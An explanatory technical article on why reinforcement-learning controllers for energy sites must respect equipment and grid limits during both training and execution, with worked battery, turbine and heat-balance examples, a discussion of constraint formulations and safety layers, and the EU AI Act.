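# Why reinforcement learning in energy systems must keep to the system's limits during both training and execution

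## Reinforcement learning and the limits of an energy system

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a form of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to control a system by acting on it and receiving a numerical reward for the results. Researchers call the controlled system the agent's environment, so an environmental constraint is a limit of that system, such as the highest temperature a boiler may reach, the lowest charge a battery may fall to, or the voltage band of a cable. The term does not refer here to rules on pollution or nature. In *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*, Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2020) counted such limits among nine obstacles to using RL in the real world, and noted that they matter both while the agent explores and in later operation. In *Safe reinforcement learning for multi-energy management systems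 with known constraint functions*, Ceusters, Ramirez Camargo and colleagues (2022) likewise called for limits to be kept in both phases in multi-energy systems, which are sites that manage electricity, heat and gas together.

Engineers often run such sites with model predictive control, which computes a schedule from a mathematical model of the plant and has mature theory for keeping to limits. But Ceusters, Putratama and colleagues (2023) point out in *An adaptive safety layer with hard constraints for safe reinforcement learning* that the method needs a detailed model in advance, including forecasts of demand, weather and prices, and that this model typically does not adapt. RL can do without the model, but the agent then has to learn what its actions do by taking them, and some may break a limit.

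### A battery and a boiler

A simple example is a site with a gas boiler and a battery, a smaller version of the one that Ceusters and colleagues simulated in 2022. The boiler delivers up to 2 MW of heat and cannot run below 10 percent of that when it is on. The battery stores 2 MWh and charges or discharges at up to 0.5 MW. Every 15 minutes the agent receives the state, a list of numbers describing the site at that moment: heat and electricity demand, wind and solar output, the electricity price, the battery's charge, the hour and the day of the week. It returns an action, which here is two set-points, one for the boiler's output and one for the battery's power. The policy is the rule that maps state to action, usually a neural network.

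Suppose the battery is 30 percent charged at 17:00, electricity is expensive, and the policy discharges at full power. Fifteen minutes at 0.5 MW removes 0.125 MWh, one sixteenth of the capacity, so the charge at 17:15 is just under 24 percent, ignoring losses. The agent then receives its reward, which in the 2022 study was a negative number made up of the energy bill and the gap between heat demand and heat production, with a further deduction for any action the constraint check rejected.

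The agent does not maximise the reward of a single step. It looks for the policy π with the highest expected sum of discounted rewards:

max over π of E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of later rewards. With γ = 0.9, the value used for the unprotected agent in that study, a reward ten steps (two and a half hours) ahead counts about 35 percent as much as an immediate one. That is enough for the agent to learn not to empty the battery at 17:00 if the price peaks at 19:00. This is a Markov decision process, a problem with states, actions, and rewards in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the present state and action.

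Exploration means trying actions not known to be best to learn what they do. The algorithm in the 2022 study explored by adding random noise to each set-point. For the unprotected agent, the noise had a standard deviation of 0.329 on a scale from −1 to +1, or about 0.16 MW for this battery, a third of its full power. The size of the noise did not depend on how close the battery was to empty. More generally, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) write in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control* that most exploration techniques take no account of an action's risk.

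### Training and execution

In online training, the agent learns while it acts on the real system. Ruddick, Ceusters and colleagues (2024) trained agents this way on home batteries in *Real-world validation of safe reinforcement learning*. Far more often, a simulation replaces the real system. The 2022 study used a simulation and treated each simulated violation as one that would have happened on site. Such work also counts as online training.

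In offline training, the agent practises in a simulator or learns from recorded data before it controls the plant. A violation in the simulator harms nobody. Policy execution means running the trained policy on the system. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (Su, Wu and colleagues, 2024) found few studies that train on real installations, mainly in low-risk settings such as building energy management. Work on power grids relies overwhelmingly on simulators built from physical models or data.

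Offline training postpones the risk, because a policy learned from a fixed set of records may meet conditions those records do not cover (distribution shift), and a simulator never matches its plant exactly. Records from a well-run plant also contain hardly any violations, as Dulac-Arnold and colleagues mention, so an agent can learn little from them about where the limits lie.

A policy trained offline can also go on learning in use. It starts from sensible behaviour, which is an advantage over starting from nothing. But if it explores as it learns, it makes random trials on live equipment, and each update produces a policy that nobody has tested. As far as the system's limits are concerned, this is online training.

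### The limits and who sets them

The most basic limit is that supply must equal demand. On the site above, the electricity grid makes up any difference in electricity, up to the capacity of the connection. Heat has no such backup, so a shortfall leaves buildings cold. Ceusters and colleagues warn that sites without a larger network to draw on can suffer power or heat outages. Other limits include the current ratings of lines, transformers and breakers, the allowed ranges for voltage and frequency, the temperature ranges of boilers, hot-water stores and rooms, and the minimum and maximum charge of batteries. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) gives a typical set of limits for one building with a battery and a heat pump. The battery must stay within its charge range, the indoor temperature between 18 and 24 degrees, and the water returning from the floor heating between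 10 and 100 degrees.

Some of these limits apply to the action itself and are easy to keep. For example, a programmer can enforce the boiler's maximum of 2 MW by leaving larger values out of the agent's options. The voltage at the far end of a cable is harder to keep within its limits because it depends on how the whole network responds to the action. Su and colleagues regard this as the primary challenge in training safe RL for power systems, whose response is nonlinear.

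Equipment makers set many of the limits, such as a battery's charge range. New Zealand's *Electricity (Safety) Regulations 2010* require any instructions a manufacturer issues to ensure that an appliance connected according to them is electrically safe. Grid codes, the technical rules for everyone on a network, set other limits. Under the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1485* (2017), a transmission system is in its normal state only if it would stay within its "operational security limits" even after any fault on a prepared list, and it enters the emergency state when it violates one or more of those limits. Contracts set others. A connection agreement typically caps the power a site may draw or feed in, and the parties can sometimes negotiate technical limits as well. ENTSO-E's *IGD Frequency ranges*, guidance from the association of European transmission operators,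 cites a rule for high-voltage direct-current links that lets the operator and the owner agree on wider frequency ranges than the code prescribes. Some limits are not written down. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues observe that system operators often take safety constraints for granted and never specify them.

The limits can also change. On 13 November 2025, New Zealand's *Electricity (Safety) Amendment Regulations 2025* widened the permitted variation in supply voltage from ±6 to ±10 percent. For the standard 230 V low-voltage supply, the permitted band is now 207 to 253 V, where it had been roughly 216 to 244 V. *Electricity Safety Amendment Regulations 2025 and Gas Safety and Measurement Amendment Regulations 2025*, a paper from the responsible ministry, MBIE, explains that the change lets networks accommodate more exports from rooftop solar panels. *Changes to electricity safety regulations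 for electrical products*, from the safety regulator, WorkSafe, also cites electric vehicle charging. A 250 V supply has therefore been within the limits since 13 November, but a policy that had learned the old band through its rewards would keep avoiding 250 V until someone retrained it.

### Brief excursions and single violations

European frequency rules set time limits as well as frequency ranges. *Commission Regulation (EU) 2016/1388* (2016), which covers the connection of large electricity users, sets no time limit for operation between 49 and 51 Hz in Continental Europe, but sets 30 minutes for 51 to 51.5 Hz. For Great Britain, the table *Frequency quality defining parameters referred to in Article 127* puts the standard range at 0.2 Hz either side of the nominal frequency. After a disturbance, it allows a momentary deviation of 0.8 Hz, with one minute to return to within 0.5 Hz and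 15 minutes to return to within 0.2 Hz. Thermal limits can work similarly, because a cable takes time to heat up.

Other limits have no such margin. Direct-current links must be able to disconnect automatically at frequencies the operator specifies, and a link set to do so disconnects the first time the frequency reaches one of those values. A breaker set to open instantly above a given current cuts off everything it supplies, however briefly the current exceeds that level. Overcharging can permanently damage a battery.

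Voltage limits fall on both sides of this division. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) lists voltage limits in power systems alongside car collisions as cases where a single violation has catastrophic consequences. Su and colleagues hold that most limits in power systems apply at every instant, but they allow some voltage and line limits to be exceeded temporarily. They treat certain voltage limits as hard, but the voltage at some nodes as a target to approach as closely as possible. The two reviews need not conflict, because how strict a voltage limit must be depends on what happens when it is violated at a particular place.

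### Soft, chance and hard constraints

Engineers express a limit as a constraint function c, a formula or learned model whose value is zero or below when the limit holds. For a battery with a floor of 10 percent,

c = 0.10 − (charge at the end of the step).

Three quarter-hours of full discharge take the battery from 30 percent to 11.25 percent. A fourth would take it to 5 percent, so c = 0.05 and the action breaks the limit. The largest discharge within the limit in that fourth quarter-hour is 0.1 MW.

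Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, distinguish three levels of safety, and the work on multi-energy systems uses the same three. A hard constraint must hold at every step t, whatever the disturbance w (a sudden rise in demand, for instance):

c(sₜ, aₜ, wₜ) ≤ 0 for all t.

A chance constraint must hold with at least a stated probability p, smaller than 1:

Pr[ c(sₜ, aₜ, wₜ) ≤ 0 ] ≥ p for all t.

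A day has 96 quarter-hour steps, so p = 0.99 permits almost one violation a day on average, or about 350 a year. Even p = 0.9999 permits three or four a year. A designer can also apply the probability to a whole run instead of a single step, as Su and colleagues do in one formula.

A soft constraint allows some excess ε and makes the agent pay for it:

c(sₜ, aₜ, wₜ) ≤ εₜ, with εₜ ≥ 0 and a penalty on εₜ that lowers the reward.

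How well this works depends on the size of the penalty relative to the other terms in the reward. In the 2022 study, the reward fell by 1 for every 10 euros of energy cost and by 1 for every 0.5 MW of surplus or missing heat. Leaving 1 MW undelivered for a quarter of an hour therefore lowered the reward by 2, as much as 20 euros of energy cost would, and saved 0.25 MWh of heat. An agent restrained only by these two terms would earn a higher reward by underheating whenever heat cost more than 80 euros per MWh. Ceusters and colleagues used the heat term only for fine adjustment inside a hard limit. The 2025 review of Lyapunov and barrier methods recommends soft constraints for exploration in simulation, for preferences rather than requirements, and for violations from which the system can recover.

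### A bound on the average

Much of safe RL rests on the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). As Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, set it out, the designer adds a cost k to the ordinary process, alongside the reward, and a threshold d for it. The agent then solves

max over π of E[ Σ γᵗ rₜ ] subject to E[ Σ γᵗ kₜ ] ≤ d.

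The constraint applies to an expectation, that is, to an average over many possible runs. Suppose k is 1 for every quarter-hour in which the battery is below its floor and 0 otherwise. Leave out discounting, and let the expected cost per day be at most 2. Now take a policy that respects the floor on nine days out of ten. On the tenth, when electricity is very expensive, it keeps the battery below the floor for 20 quarter-hours, or five hours. Its expected daily cost is

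0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 20 = 2,

and it satisfies the CMDP. If five hours below the floor ruin the battery, they ruin it on the tenth day all the same.

Researchers do publish thresholds of this size. *Improving Policy Optimization via ε-Retrain* (2024) allows a robot to collide during up to 20 steps of a 500-step training episode. The same 4 percent would be nearly four quarter-hours a day at the site above. The paper sets the threshold at 350 for a small power network, partly because the cost there includes energy losses, which no policy can avoid.

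A smaller threshold makes the bound more useful. With a cost of 0 or 1 per step, the probability of any violation during the day is at most the expected total cost, so d = 0.01 keeps it to 1 percent or less, and d = 0 rules out violations in theory. Setting d = 2 does not limit this probability. *Enforcing Hard Constraints with Soft Barriers* (2022) raises a related objection, that a limit on expected cumulative cost controls the probability of reaching an unsafe state only indirectly.

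A common training method applies a penalty weight to the cost, raising the weight when the measured cost exceeds d and lowering it when the cost falls below d. The weight therefore responds to violations that have already happened. Kushwaha and colleagues note that designers often use external mechanisms instead for limits that must hold at every step. Limits on averages are still reasonable for some tasks where a brief deviation does no harm if the long-term figure is acceptable. Su and colleagues name planning, storage optimisation and load scheduling as examples.

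### Between the agent and the equipment

A safety layer is a component between the agent and the energy system that checks each proposed action against the constraint functions before the system carries it out. If the action would break a limit, the layer blocks or replaces it, using methods that vary between studies.

Plants also have an older form of protection in their low-level controllers. The agent in the running example issues set-points only every 15 minutes, and in between, these controllers continuously adjust the equipment to hold those set-points. They are usually proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controllers, which correct a deviation according to its present size, accumulated history and rate of change. Ceusters and colleagues left them out of the simulation in their 2023 paper and estimated the resulting control error at about 5 percent. However, a PID controller tracks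 whatever set-point it receives, even a harmful one.

Relays measure current, voltage or frequency and signal a breaker to open when the value passes a setting. *The Electricity Safety, Quality and Continuity Regulations (Northern Ireland) 2012* (2012) require distributors to fit fuses or automatic switching devices where necessary, to limit the number of consumers a fault affects. The New Zealand regulations of 2010 require every installation to have at least one of three safety measures, one of which is automatic interruption of supply on a fault. These devices contain damage after a fault by cutting off customers' supply, so an agent that regularly triggers them is failing at its task even if no equipment is damaged. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues warn that when designers add a watchdog around a learned controller, training may produce a policy that relies on the watchdog to intervene, unless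 the controller itself takes the limits into account.

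## The argument for keeping limits in training and in execution

Ceusters and colleagues put the argument into one sentence of their 2022 paper. Since RL has to interact with its environment, they wrote, designers must guard against violations of the environment's limits "both during online training as during pure policy execution". The reasoning behind that sentence has six steps:

1. An RL agent learns what its actions do by taking them.
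2. While it explores, it takes some actions whose effects it cannot yet predict.
3. On a real energy system, those actions change real temperatures, voltages and battery charge.
4. An agent that trains on the real system can therefore break the system's limits during training.
5. Offline training removes this risk, but it tests the policy only in the states that the simulator or the records contained.
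6. The real system can enter other states, so the finished policy can still break limits in execution.

Exploration risks violating a limit only if the agent has no reliable way to check whether an action would violate it. The agent may have such a check even when it cannot predict an action's reward. For example, if the designer can write down the battery's constraint function, the agent can experiment freely while keeping the charge above 10 percent.

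Without such a check, random exploration soon violates the limit. At 11.25 percent charge, the battery from the running example can discharge at no more than 0.1 MW for the next quarter-hour. Even if the policy has learned to leave the battery idle at that charge, exploration noise with a standard deviation of 0.16 MW, as in the 2022 study, pushes the discharge above 0.1 MW about 27 percent of the time, assuming normally distributed noise. At exactly 10 percent charge, the chance of a violation is one half.

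Ceusters and colleagues reviewed earlier RL studies of multi-energy systems, including their own benchmark, and judged that all of them had neglected or greatly simplified the systems' limits, knowingly or not. A few studies of microgrids and wind farms had enforced hard limits, but most of these relied on a physical model and a separate optimisation.

Dulac-Arnold and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion two years earlier. They pointed out that a real system has no separate training environment and that often only one such system exists, so the agent has to act reasonably and safely while it is still learning. Exploratory actions, they wrote, are "rarely without consequence". Their experiments show why so few people train on real plants. Each algorithm trained for 30,000 episodes per task in simulation, which would take 82 years if each episode were a day at an energy site.

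They also describe a conflict between safety in training and safety in execution. An agent that explores cautiously on a real system generates data covering very few states and actions, so a policy trained offline on those data will meet unfamiliar states sooner. Safety in both phases has since become part of how the field defines safe RL. Kushwaha and colleagues, in the April 2026 version of their survey, define its goal as maximising reward while satisfying the constraints in training and in deployment.

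### An earlier version for gas turbines

A team at Siemens had made half of this argument in 2008. Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues (2008), in *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, asked how an agent could explore on a plant built for production without damaging it. They tested their answer on a simplified simulation of a gas turbine. More fuel gives more power, but at high output the combustion chamber starts to hum, and heavy humming can damage the turbine. At each step the agent lowers, keeps or raises the fuel f, on a scale from 0 to 1, by 0.05. The humming h and the reward r then follow from

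h(next) = max( 2 · f(next) · h, f(next)/5 )

r = 4f² − ( (h − f/5)/5 )²

where f and h in the second line are the new values. A reward below −1 counts as damage. Above half fuel, 2f is greater than 1, so humming already above its minimum grows at every step. Suppose the turbine is at fuel 0.90 and humming 3, and the controller reduces the fuel as fast as it can:

| Step | Fuel | Humming | Reward |
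|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.90 | 3.00 | 2.92 |
| 1 | 0.85 | 5.10 | 1.92 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 8.16 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 12.24 | −3.60 |

Keeping or raising the fuel makes the humming grow even faster, so damage is certain from the start. Hans and colleagues call such a starting state supercritical, meaning that no policy can guarantee avoiding damage from it. Yet the reward in that state is 2.92, far above the optimal policy's average of 1.166. Hans and colleagues also noted that the usual exploration methods always carry some chance of damage because they choose some actions at random.

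The 2008 paper says much less about execution. It notes that an optimal policy is not necessarily safe and defines what a safe policy would be. But it reports average rewards for the final trained policies without saying whether any of them crossed the damage threshold. A patent application that Hans and colleagues filed for Siemens in September 2008 proposes the exploration method for real operation as well as for simulation. The case for limits in training had therefore been made 14 years before the 2022 paper, but the case for limits in execution was only implied.

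### Counting violations

An agent that makes 96 decisions a day makes 35,040 a year. If one action in 1,000 is unsafe, it will commit about 35 violations a year, or roughly one every ten days. The chance of a day without a violation is 0.999⁹⁶, or 91 percent. For 30 days, it is under 6 percent.

Testing can only push the estimate down slowly. Suppose a policy runs for a full test year without a violation, and suppose each step breaks a limit with the same probability p, independently of the others. The highest p still compatible with this result at 95 percent confidence satisfies

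(1 − p)³⁵⁰⁴⁰ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3.0 / 35,040.

A year without violations is still consistent with an average rate of about three a year. It takes three years without violations to show that the rate is below one a year, and thirty to show that it is below one every ten years.

Violations at an energy site are unlikely to be independent, because a cold spell or a run of high prices lasts for many steps. If whole weeks are the independent unit, the same calculation with 52 weeks allows for about 2.9 bad weeks a year, and each bad week could contain dozens of violations. The test year may also have been mild. A cold spell that comes once in ten years on average has a 90 percent chance of missing any given test year, and a test without one provides no evidence about how the policy behaves during such a spell.

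### Training only in a simulator

One objection is that the agent can do all its exploring in a simulator, so that only the finished policy runs on the plant. This is correct as far as training is concerned, and much research assumes it. In *SB-TRPO*, Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) present a method for tasks in which any violation is catastrophic. They assume that training takes place in simulation or another controlled setting, and they leave safe exploration out of scope.

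A policy that keeps to the limits in simulation may still break them in execution. Simulated years are easy to run, and a thousand of them without a violation would bound the violation rate at about three per thousand years, but only for the simulated plant. If the real hot-water store loses heat faster than the simulated one, the bound would not apply to the real plant. A simulator accurate enough to establish a policy's safety is also a detailed model of the site, and building one takes much of the work that RL was meant to save.

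### Penalising violations

Soft constraints with a large penalty for each violation can still leave the agent better off risking one, because it weighs the penalty by its probability. Suppose that discharging close to the minimum charge adds 0.5 to the reward and breaks the limit once in 1,000 times. The penalty has to exceed 500 before the agent does better by holding back. If the risk is one in 10,000, even a penalty of 1,000 is too small to deter it.

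Raising the penalty further can make a policy too cautious to do its task. Wagner and colleagues report that methods with adjustable penalty weights often have this problem when the weights are large, and often produce unsafe policies when the weights are small. Hao, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees*, add that the agent gets little feedback once violations become rare. At the example site, an agent that violates a limit once in 1,000 steps would receive a penalty about every ten days, and one that does so once in 35,040 steps would receive one a year.

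Kushwaha and colleagues mention a stricter variant in which any violation ends the run in a permanent failure state with a heavy penalty. This makes the reward act more like a hard limit, but the agent still has to violate the limit to learn where it is. Penalties can also keep the agent within limits during training but fail to do so in testing.

### Constrained algorithms on operational limits

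Most constrained RL algorithms use more refined methods than a fixed penalty. *SafeOR-Gym* (Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues, 2025) examines how eight of them handle the limits of industrial operation, using nine simulated planning and scheduling problems built for the study, several of them from power systems. In the unit commitment problem, the agent decides which of five generators run in each hour of a day and at what output, subject to limits on how fast output may change and how soon a generator may restart. In the storage problem, it runs three generators and three batteries on a small network where one of the three lines is out of service because of wildfire risk.

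The target for each algorithm was an accumulated violation cost of at most 25 per episode. The best algorithm, which combines an adjustable penalty weight with a cap on how far each update may change the policy, met this target in five environments. The two weakest met it in one. The problems that at least one algorithm solved to what Ramanujam and colleagues call reasonable optimality include both power-system problems just described. That standard is lenient, since it requires a reward within 35 percent of the best possible and a violation cost below 25, whereas a hard limit would require a violation cost of zero.

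No algorithm reached even that standard on a blending problem or on two chemical production scheduling problems. Ramanujam and colleagues attribute this to the structure of these problems, in which a small change to an action can suddenly make it infeasible. The same can happen with the boiler in the running example, which must be either off or at 10 percent output or more. Their explanation is incomplete, though, because unit commitment also involves on-off decisions.

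In unit commitment, one algorithm's violation cost in evaluation differed from its cost at the end of training by more than 100 and by more than 30 percent. The same happened with two algorithms in the storage problem. The simulated system was deterministic, so changes in weather or demand cannot explain the gap. Ramanujam and colleagues suggest that it arises because these algorithms estimate costs from stored data produced by earlier versions of the policy. If so, a good record in training can be a poor guide to execution even when the plant behaves exactly as before.

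In both power-system problems, when a command exceeded certain limits, the simulator also changed it to the nearest allowed value and recorded the violation. A real network corrects commands this way only if someone has installed a component to do it.

Correcting an action after the agent has chosen it keeps to the limit at that step if the constraint function is exact and the correction finds an allowed action. Ramanujam and colleagues' conclusion that penalties and such corrections "cannot guarantee feasibility" is therefore too sweeping for corrections.

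### Relying on breakers

The breakers, fuses and relays already in power systems are worth having as a last resort, but they do poorly as the main protection against the agent's mistakes because of how often they would act and what they measure. If each of the 35 yearly violations in the calculation above opened the site's main breaker, the site would lose its grid supply about every ten days.

Breakers also don't measure many of the limits. A building that gets too little heat draws no excess current, so no breaker trips. A protective device must also act early enough. In the turbine example, a device that reduced the fuel at the agent's own rate would have to step in before the humming reached 3 at 90 percent fuel, while the reward was still high. If it waited for the damage threshold, it would be several steps too late. A full shutdown might save the turbine, but its output would be lost.

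### Using model predictive control instead

Model predictive control builds the limits into every schedule it calculates. Where a good model exists, this is a strong objection to using RL at all. In *SafeOR-Gym*, a conventional optimisation solver found the best solution to the deterministic problems while enforcing every constraint, including the problems on which all eight learning algorithms failed. But the solver had the exact equations. On a real site, the controller enforces the limits only in its model, so a wrong forecast or a worn component can still lead to a violation.

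In favour of RL, Ceusters and colleagues cite their earlier benchmark on two simulated sites, where trained agents could match or outperform a linear form of model predictive control. Ruddick and colleagues have since compared the two approaches on real batteries. People who prefer model predictive control because it respects limits agree that the limits must hold, so their objection does not weaken the argument for keeping them. The disagreement is over how much modelling is worth doing.

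The 2022 approach requires less modelling because it needs constraint functions but no price predictions or separate objective. How much less depends on the limit. The constraint function for the battery contains a one-line model of the charge at the end of the step, while one for the voltage at the far end of a cable would have to include a model of a good part of the network.

### What learning without violations requires

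Data from the plant alone can never rule out that an untried action will break a limit. Two plants can behave identically until the agent tries an action that breaks a limit in only one of them. Before then, the agent has the same data in both cases and cannot tell which plant it is controlling, so it needs some knowledge from another source to rule out a violation.

It can come from a controller already known to be safe. Hans and colleagues require that safe policies exist and that exploration begins in a safe state. The agent then needs a backup policy, which brings the plant back to familiar territory, and a safety function. Before each new action, the safety function estimates the lowest reward the plant would see if it took the action and then handed control to the backup policy. If that estimate stays above the damage threshold, the agent may go ahead. Existing plants often have a basic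 controller that can serve as the backup. Where there is none, the team proposed learning one from recorded data by maximising the lowest reward still to come instead of the sum of rewards:

Q(s, a) = min over s′ of min[ r, max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) ],

where s′ is the next state and a′ the action taken there.

With a simple hand-written backup policy (raise the fuel at 0.4 or below, otherwise cut it), the agent explored most of the safe region without damage. It also avoided damage with a backup learned from 324 recorded steps, but explored less, because a poorer backup makes more actions look unsafe. The quality of the backup therefore limits how much the agent can learn. The agent has to learn the safety function from data, and Hans and colleagues left open how to estimate that function's errors, so their experiment succeeded but does not prove that the method is safe.

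Constraint functions known in advance give a firmer guarantee. The check then works for any policy, and in the 2022 simulation it worked even for random ones. Ceusters and colleagues argue that methods without such functions can at best satisfy a chance constraint. But the guarantee depends on how accurate the function is, and looking one step ahead is not always enough. Hao and colleagues distinguish states that satisfy the limits now from states in which the policy will keep satisfying them, much as Hans and colleagues did with their supercritical states.

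Suppose that between 18:00 and 19:00 the site will need 0.3 MW more than its grid connection can deliver. At 17:00 the battery is 30 percent charged, and the agent discharges it at full power for a quarter of an hour. The charge falls to 23.75 percent, which is above the 10 percent floor, so the action passes the check. But only 0.275 MWh now remains above the floor, enough to cover the shortfall for 55 minutes. Unless the battery recharges before 18:00, the site will break either the battery limit or the connection limit just before 19:00.

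An agent can reach a point where no allowed action is left. One of the two methods in the 2022 paper has the agent propose new actions until one passes the check, so it never stops if none can pass. The 2026 version of *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* lists this kind of deadlock among the open problems of barrier methods, which use a mathematical function to mark the edge of the safe region. A designer can avoid deadlock by checking that a safe fallback remains available after each action, which requires some knowledge of the future.

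If the constraint function is unknown, a bound on how the plant may behave can take its place. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* treats the constraint as unknown but assumes that it varies in a regular way across states and actions. It expresses this assumption with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives each estimate a margin of uncertainty. Under these conditions, the algorithm provably explores everything it can safely reach without breaking the constraint. Equipment whose behaviour changes abruptly, for instance when a compressor switches on, may not meet this assumption.

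*Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) proposes a method for systems such as data-centre cooling units. The method learns a linear model of the plant from past records and uses it in a formula that corrects each action. This is meant to prevent any limit violation during learning. However, the records consist of arbitrary actions, which someone must have taken before the protection was in place.

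Theoretical work in 2025 and 2026 has mostly improved what can be proved about the end of training. Wagner and colleagues show that, in a problem with finitely many states, an idealised form of their update drives the expected violation cost to zero as the number of updates goes to infinity, provided that a policy with zero cost exists. This result does not guarantee anything about violations during training, and the version that can be run in practice has weaker, local guarantees.

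The paper by Hao and colleagues also bounds the number of updates needed to bring the predicted risk close to its minimum. The proof assumes exact gradients and a deterministic plant. In an emergency-braking test, the finished policy stayed within the limits from every state tested, and its result was on average 1.05 percent short of the optimum. The proof again guarantees only that risk falls, so the agent may still violate limits while it learns. According to the 2026 review, execution poses another open problem, because a mathematical certificate of safety may no longer hold when a neural network only approximates it or when conditions shift after training.

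### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act classes an AI system as high-risk if it is intended as a safety component in the management and operation of the supply of electricity, gas, heating or water. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act to exclude systems that serve only non-safety purposes, such as optimisation or automation, but to include any system whose failure would endanger health and safety. The amendment came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). An agent that only shifts battery charging to cheaper hours would normally fall outside the high-risk class, while one whose failure could leave a hospital without heat might fall inside it, as might a learned safety layer meant to protect people or property. The draft examples in the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*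 include neither battery nor boiler controllers. They treat a system that forecasts demand to optimise the grid as outside the class because separate systems handle the core safety functions, and the same reasoning would favour excluding an agent behind an independent safety layer. The duties for high-risk systems in energy supply apply from 2 December 2027, instead of the original date of 2 August 2026. A system already in service by then is subject to these duties only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

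## A simulated heat and power site: violations before, during and after training

Ceusters and colleagues supported their 2022 argument with an experiment on a simulated site. They trained one agent without protection and others with three different safety layers, and measured how far each missed the site's heat demand before and after training.

### The site and its heat balance

The site is the full version of the boiler-and-battery example. It also has a heat pump, a hot-water tank that stores heat, and a combined heat and power (CHP) unit, which burns gas to generate electricity and delivers the waste heat.

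| Device | Capacity | Lowest output when running |
|---|---|---|
| Gas boiler | 2.0 MW heat | 10% |
| Heat pump | 1.0 MW heat | 25% |
| CHP unit | 1.0 MW heat, 0.8 MW electricity | 50% |
| Heat store | 0.5 MW in or out, 3.5 MWh | none |
| Battery | 0.5 MW in or out, 2.0 MWh | none |
| Wind turbine | 0.8 MW electricity | 1.5% |
| Solar panels | 1.0 MW electricity | none |

The agent controls the first five devices, while wind and solar output depend on the weather. A simulator with 2,548 equations stands in for the real plant.

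Most of the site's limits needed no check. The agent could only choose outputs within each device's range, and Ceusters and colleagues assumed a grid connection large enough to absorb any surplus or shortage of electricity. They left out limits on how fast a device may change its output and how long it must run, and their list of constraints has no limit on the battery's charge. The safety layer therefore had one limit to check, the heat balance:

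| boiler + heat pump + CHP unit + heat store − demand | ≤ tolerance, at every step.

Heat released from the store counts as positive, and heat taken in counts as negative. Ceusters and colleagues set the tolerance at 15 percent, which they acknowledged was relatively high, to keep the computing effort low. They defined it as a share of total demand over the evaluation period, although the limit applies to each quarter-hour, and did not explain how the tolerance applies to a single step. The worked example below assumes that it is 15 percent of demand at that step.

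To apply the limit, the layer has to predict how much heat each device will deliver for a given set-point. This is not simple. A heat pump's efficiency, for example, depends on the temperatures on both of its sides. Ceusters and colleagues assumed that the site had historical data and used them to fit a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. On data held back for testing, the mean error was 7.2 kW for the boiler, 6.1 kW for the heat pump, 4.3 kW for the CHP unit and 12.9 kW for the heat store.

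### The agent

All the agents used TD3 (twin delayed deep deterministic policy gradient), an algorithm for continuous actions. The policy is a neural network, called the actor, that turns the nine numbers describing the site into five set-points. Two other networks, the critics, each estimate the long-run reward of an action. TD3 uses the lower estimate because a single critic tends to overestimate, and it updates the actor less often than the critics.

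TD3 learns from stored records, each holding a state, an action, the reward and the next state. The recorded action does not have to come from the current policy, so a designer can add records for actions that never reached the plant. The safety layers use such records to teach the agent about its rejected proposals.

Each training run lasted 525,150 quarter-hour steps, or about 15 years, in a simulated environment that covered one year. Ceusters and colleagues ran each agent five times and averaged the results over a separate evaluation week of 672 steps.

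### Three ways to handle a rejected action

Suppose heat demand is 1,300 kW and the heat store is idle. The agent proposes 500 kW from the boiler, 500 kW from the heat pump and 700 kW from the CHP unit. The total of 1,700 kW is 400 kW too high, and the tolerance allows only 195 kW, so the check rejects the proposal. The three layers respond as follows, with figures in kW, rounded:

| | Boiler | Heat pump | CHP unit | Total | Surplus |
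|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's proposal | 500 | 500 | 700 | 1,700 | 400 |
| SafeFallback | 300 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,300 | 0 |
| GiveSafe (one possible outcome) | 400 | 400 | 600 | 1,400 | 100 |
| OptLayer | 432 | 432 | 632 | 1,495 | 195 |

**SafeFallback** hands the decision to a simple priority rule. If demand is below 500 kW, the boiler covers all of it. If demand is between 500 and 1,000 kW, the CHP unit covers it. Above that, the CHP unit runs at full output and the boiler supplies the rest. Here, the CHP unit supplies 1,000 kW and the boiler 300 kW.

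The agent then receives one record with the rule's action and the reward it earned, and a second with its own rejected action, the same next state and a reward lower by 1. The second record is invented, since nobody knows what the rejected action would have led to. The agent learns from it that its proposal was worse than the rule's action, but the deduction is the same whether the proposal was 400 kW or 2,000 kW too high.

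**GiveSafe** makes the agent choose again until a proposal passes, so it needs no rule. For every rejected proposal, the agent receives a record in which the site stays in the same state and the reward is −50. The reward is −40 instead if the proposal would have run the CHP unit above a certain level, presumably to steer the agent towards using it. The agent learns which proposals fail, but it has to find a good action itself.

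**OptLayer** moves the proposal to the nearest action that satisfies the constraints. Pham, De Magistris and Tachibana (2017), in *OptLayer*, developed it for robot arms. For a proposal ã it solves

min over a of ½ ‖a − ã‖², subject to the constraints on a.

In the example, the total has to fall by 205 kW to reach the upper limit of 1,495 kW. If distance is measured in kilowatts, the nearest solution lowers each device's power by the same amount, about 68 kW. If distance is measured as a share of each device's capacity, the boiler's power falls by 137 kW and that of the other two devices by 34 kW each.

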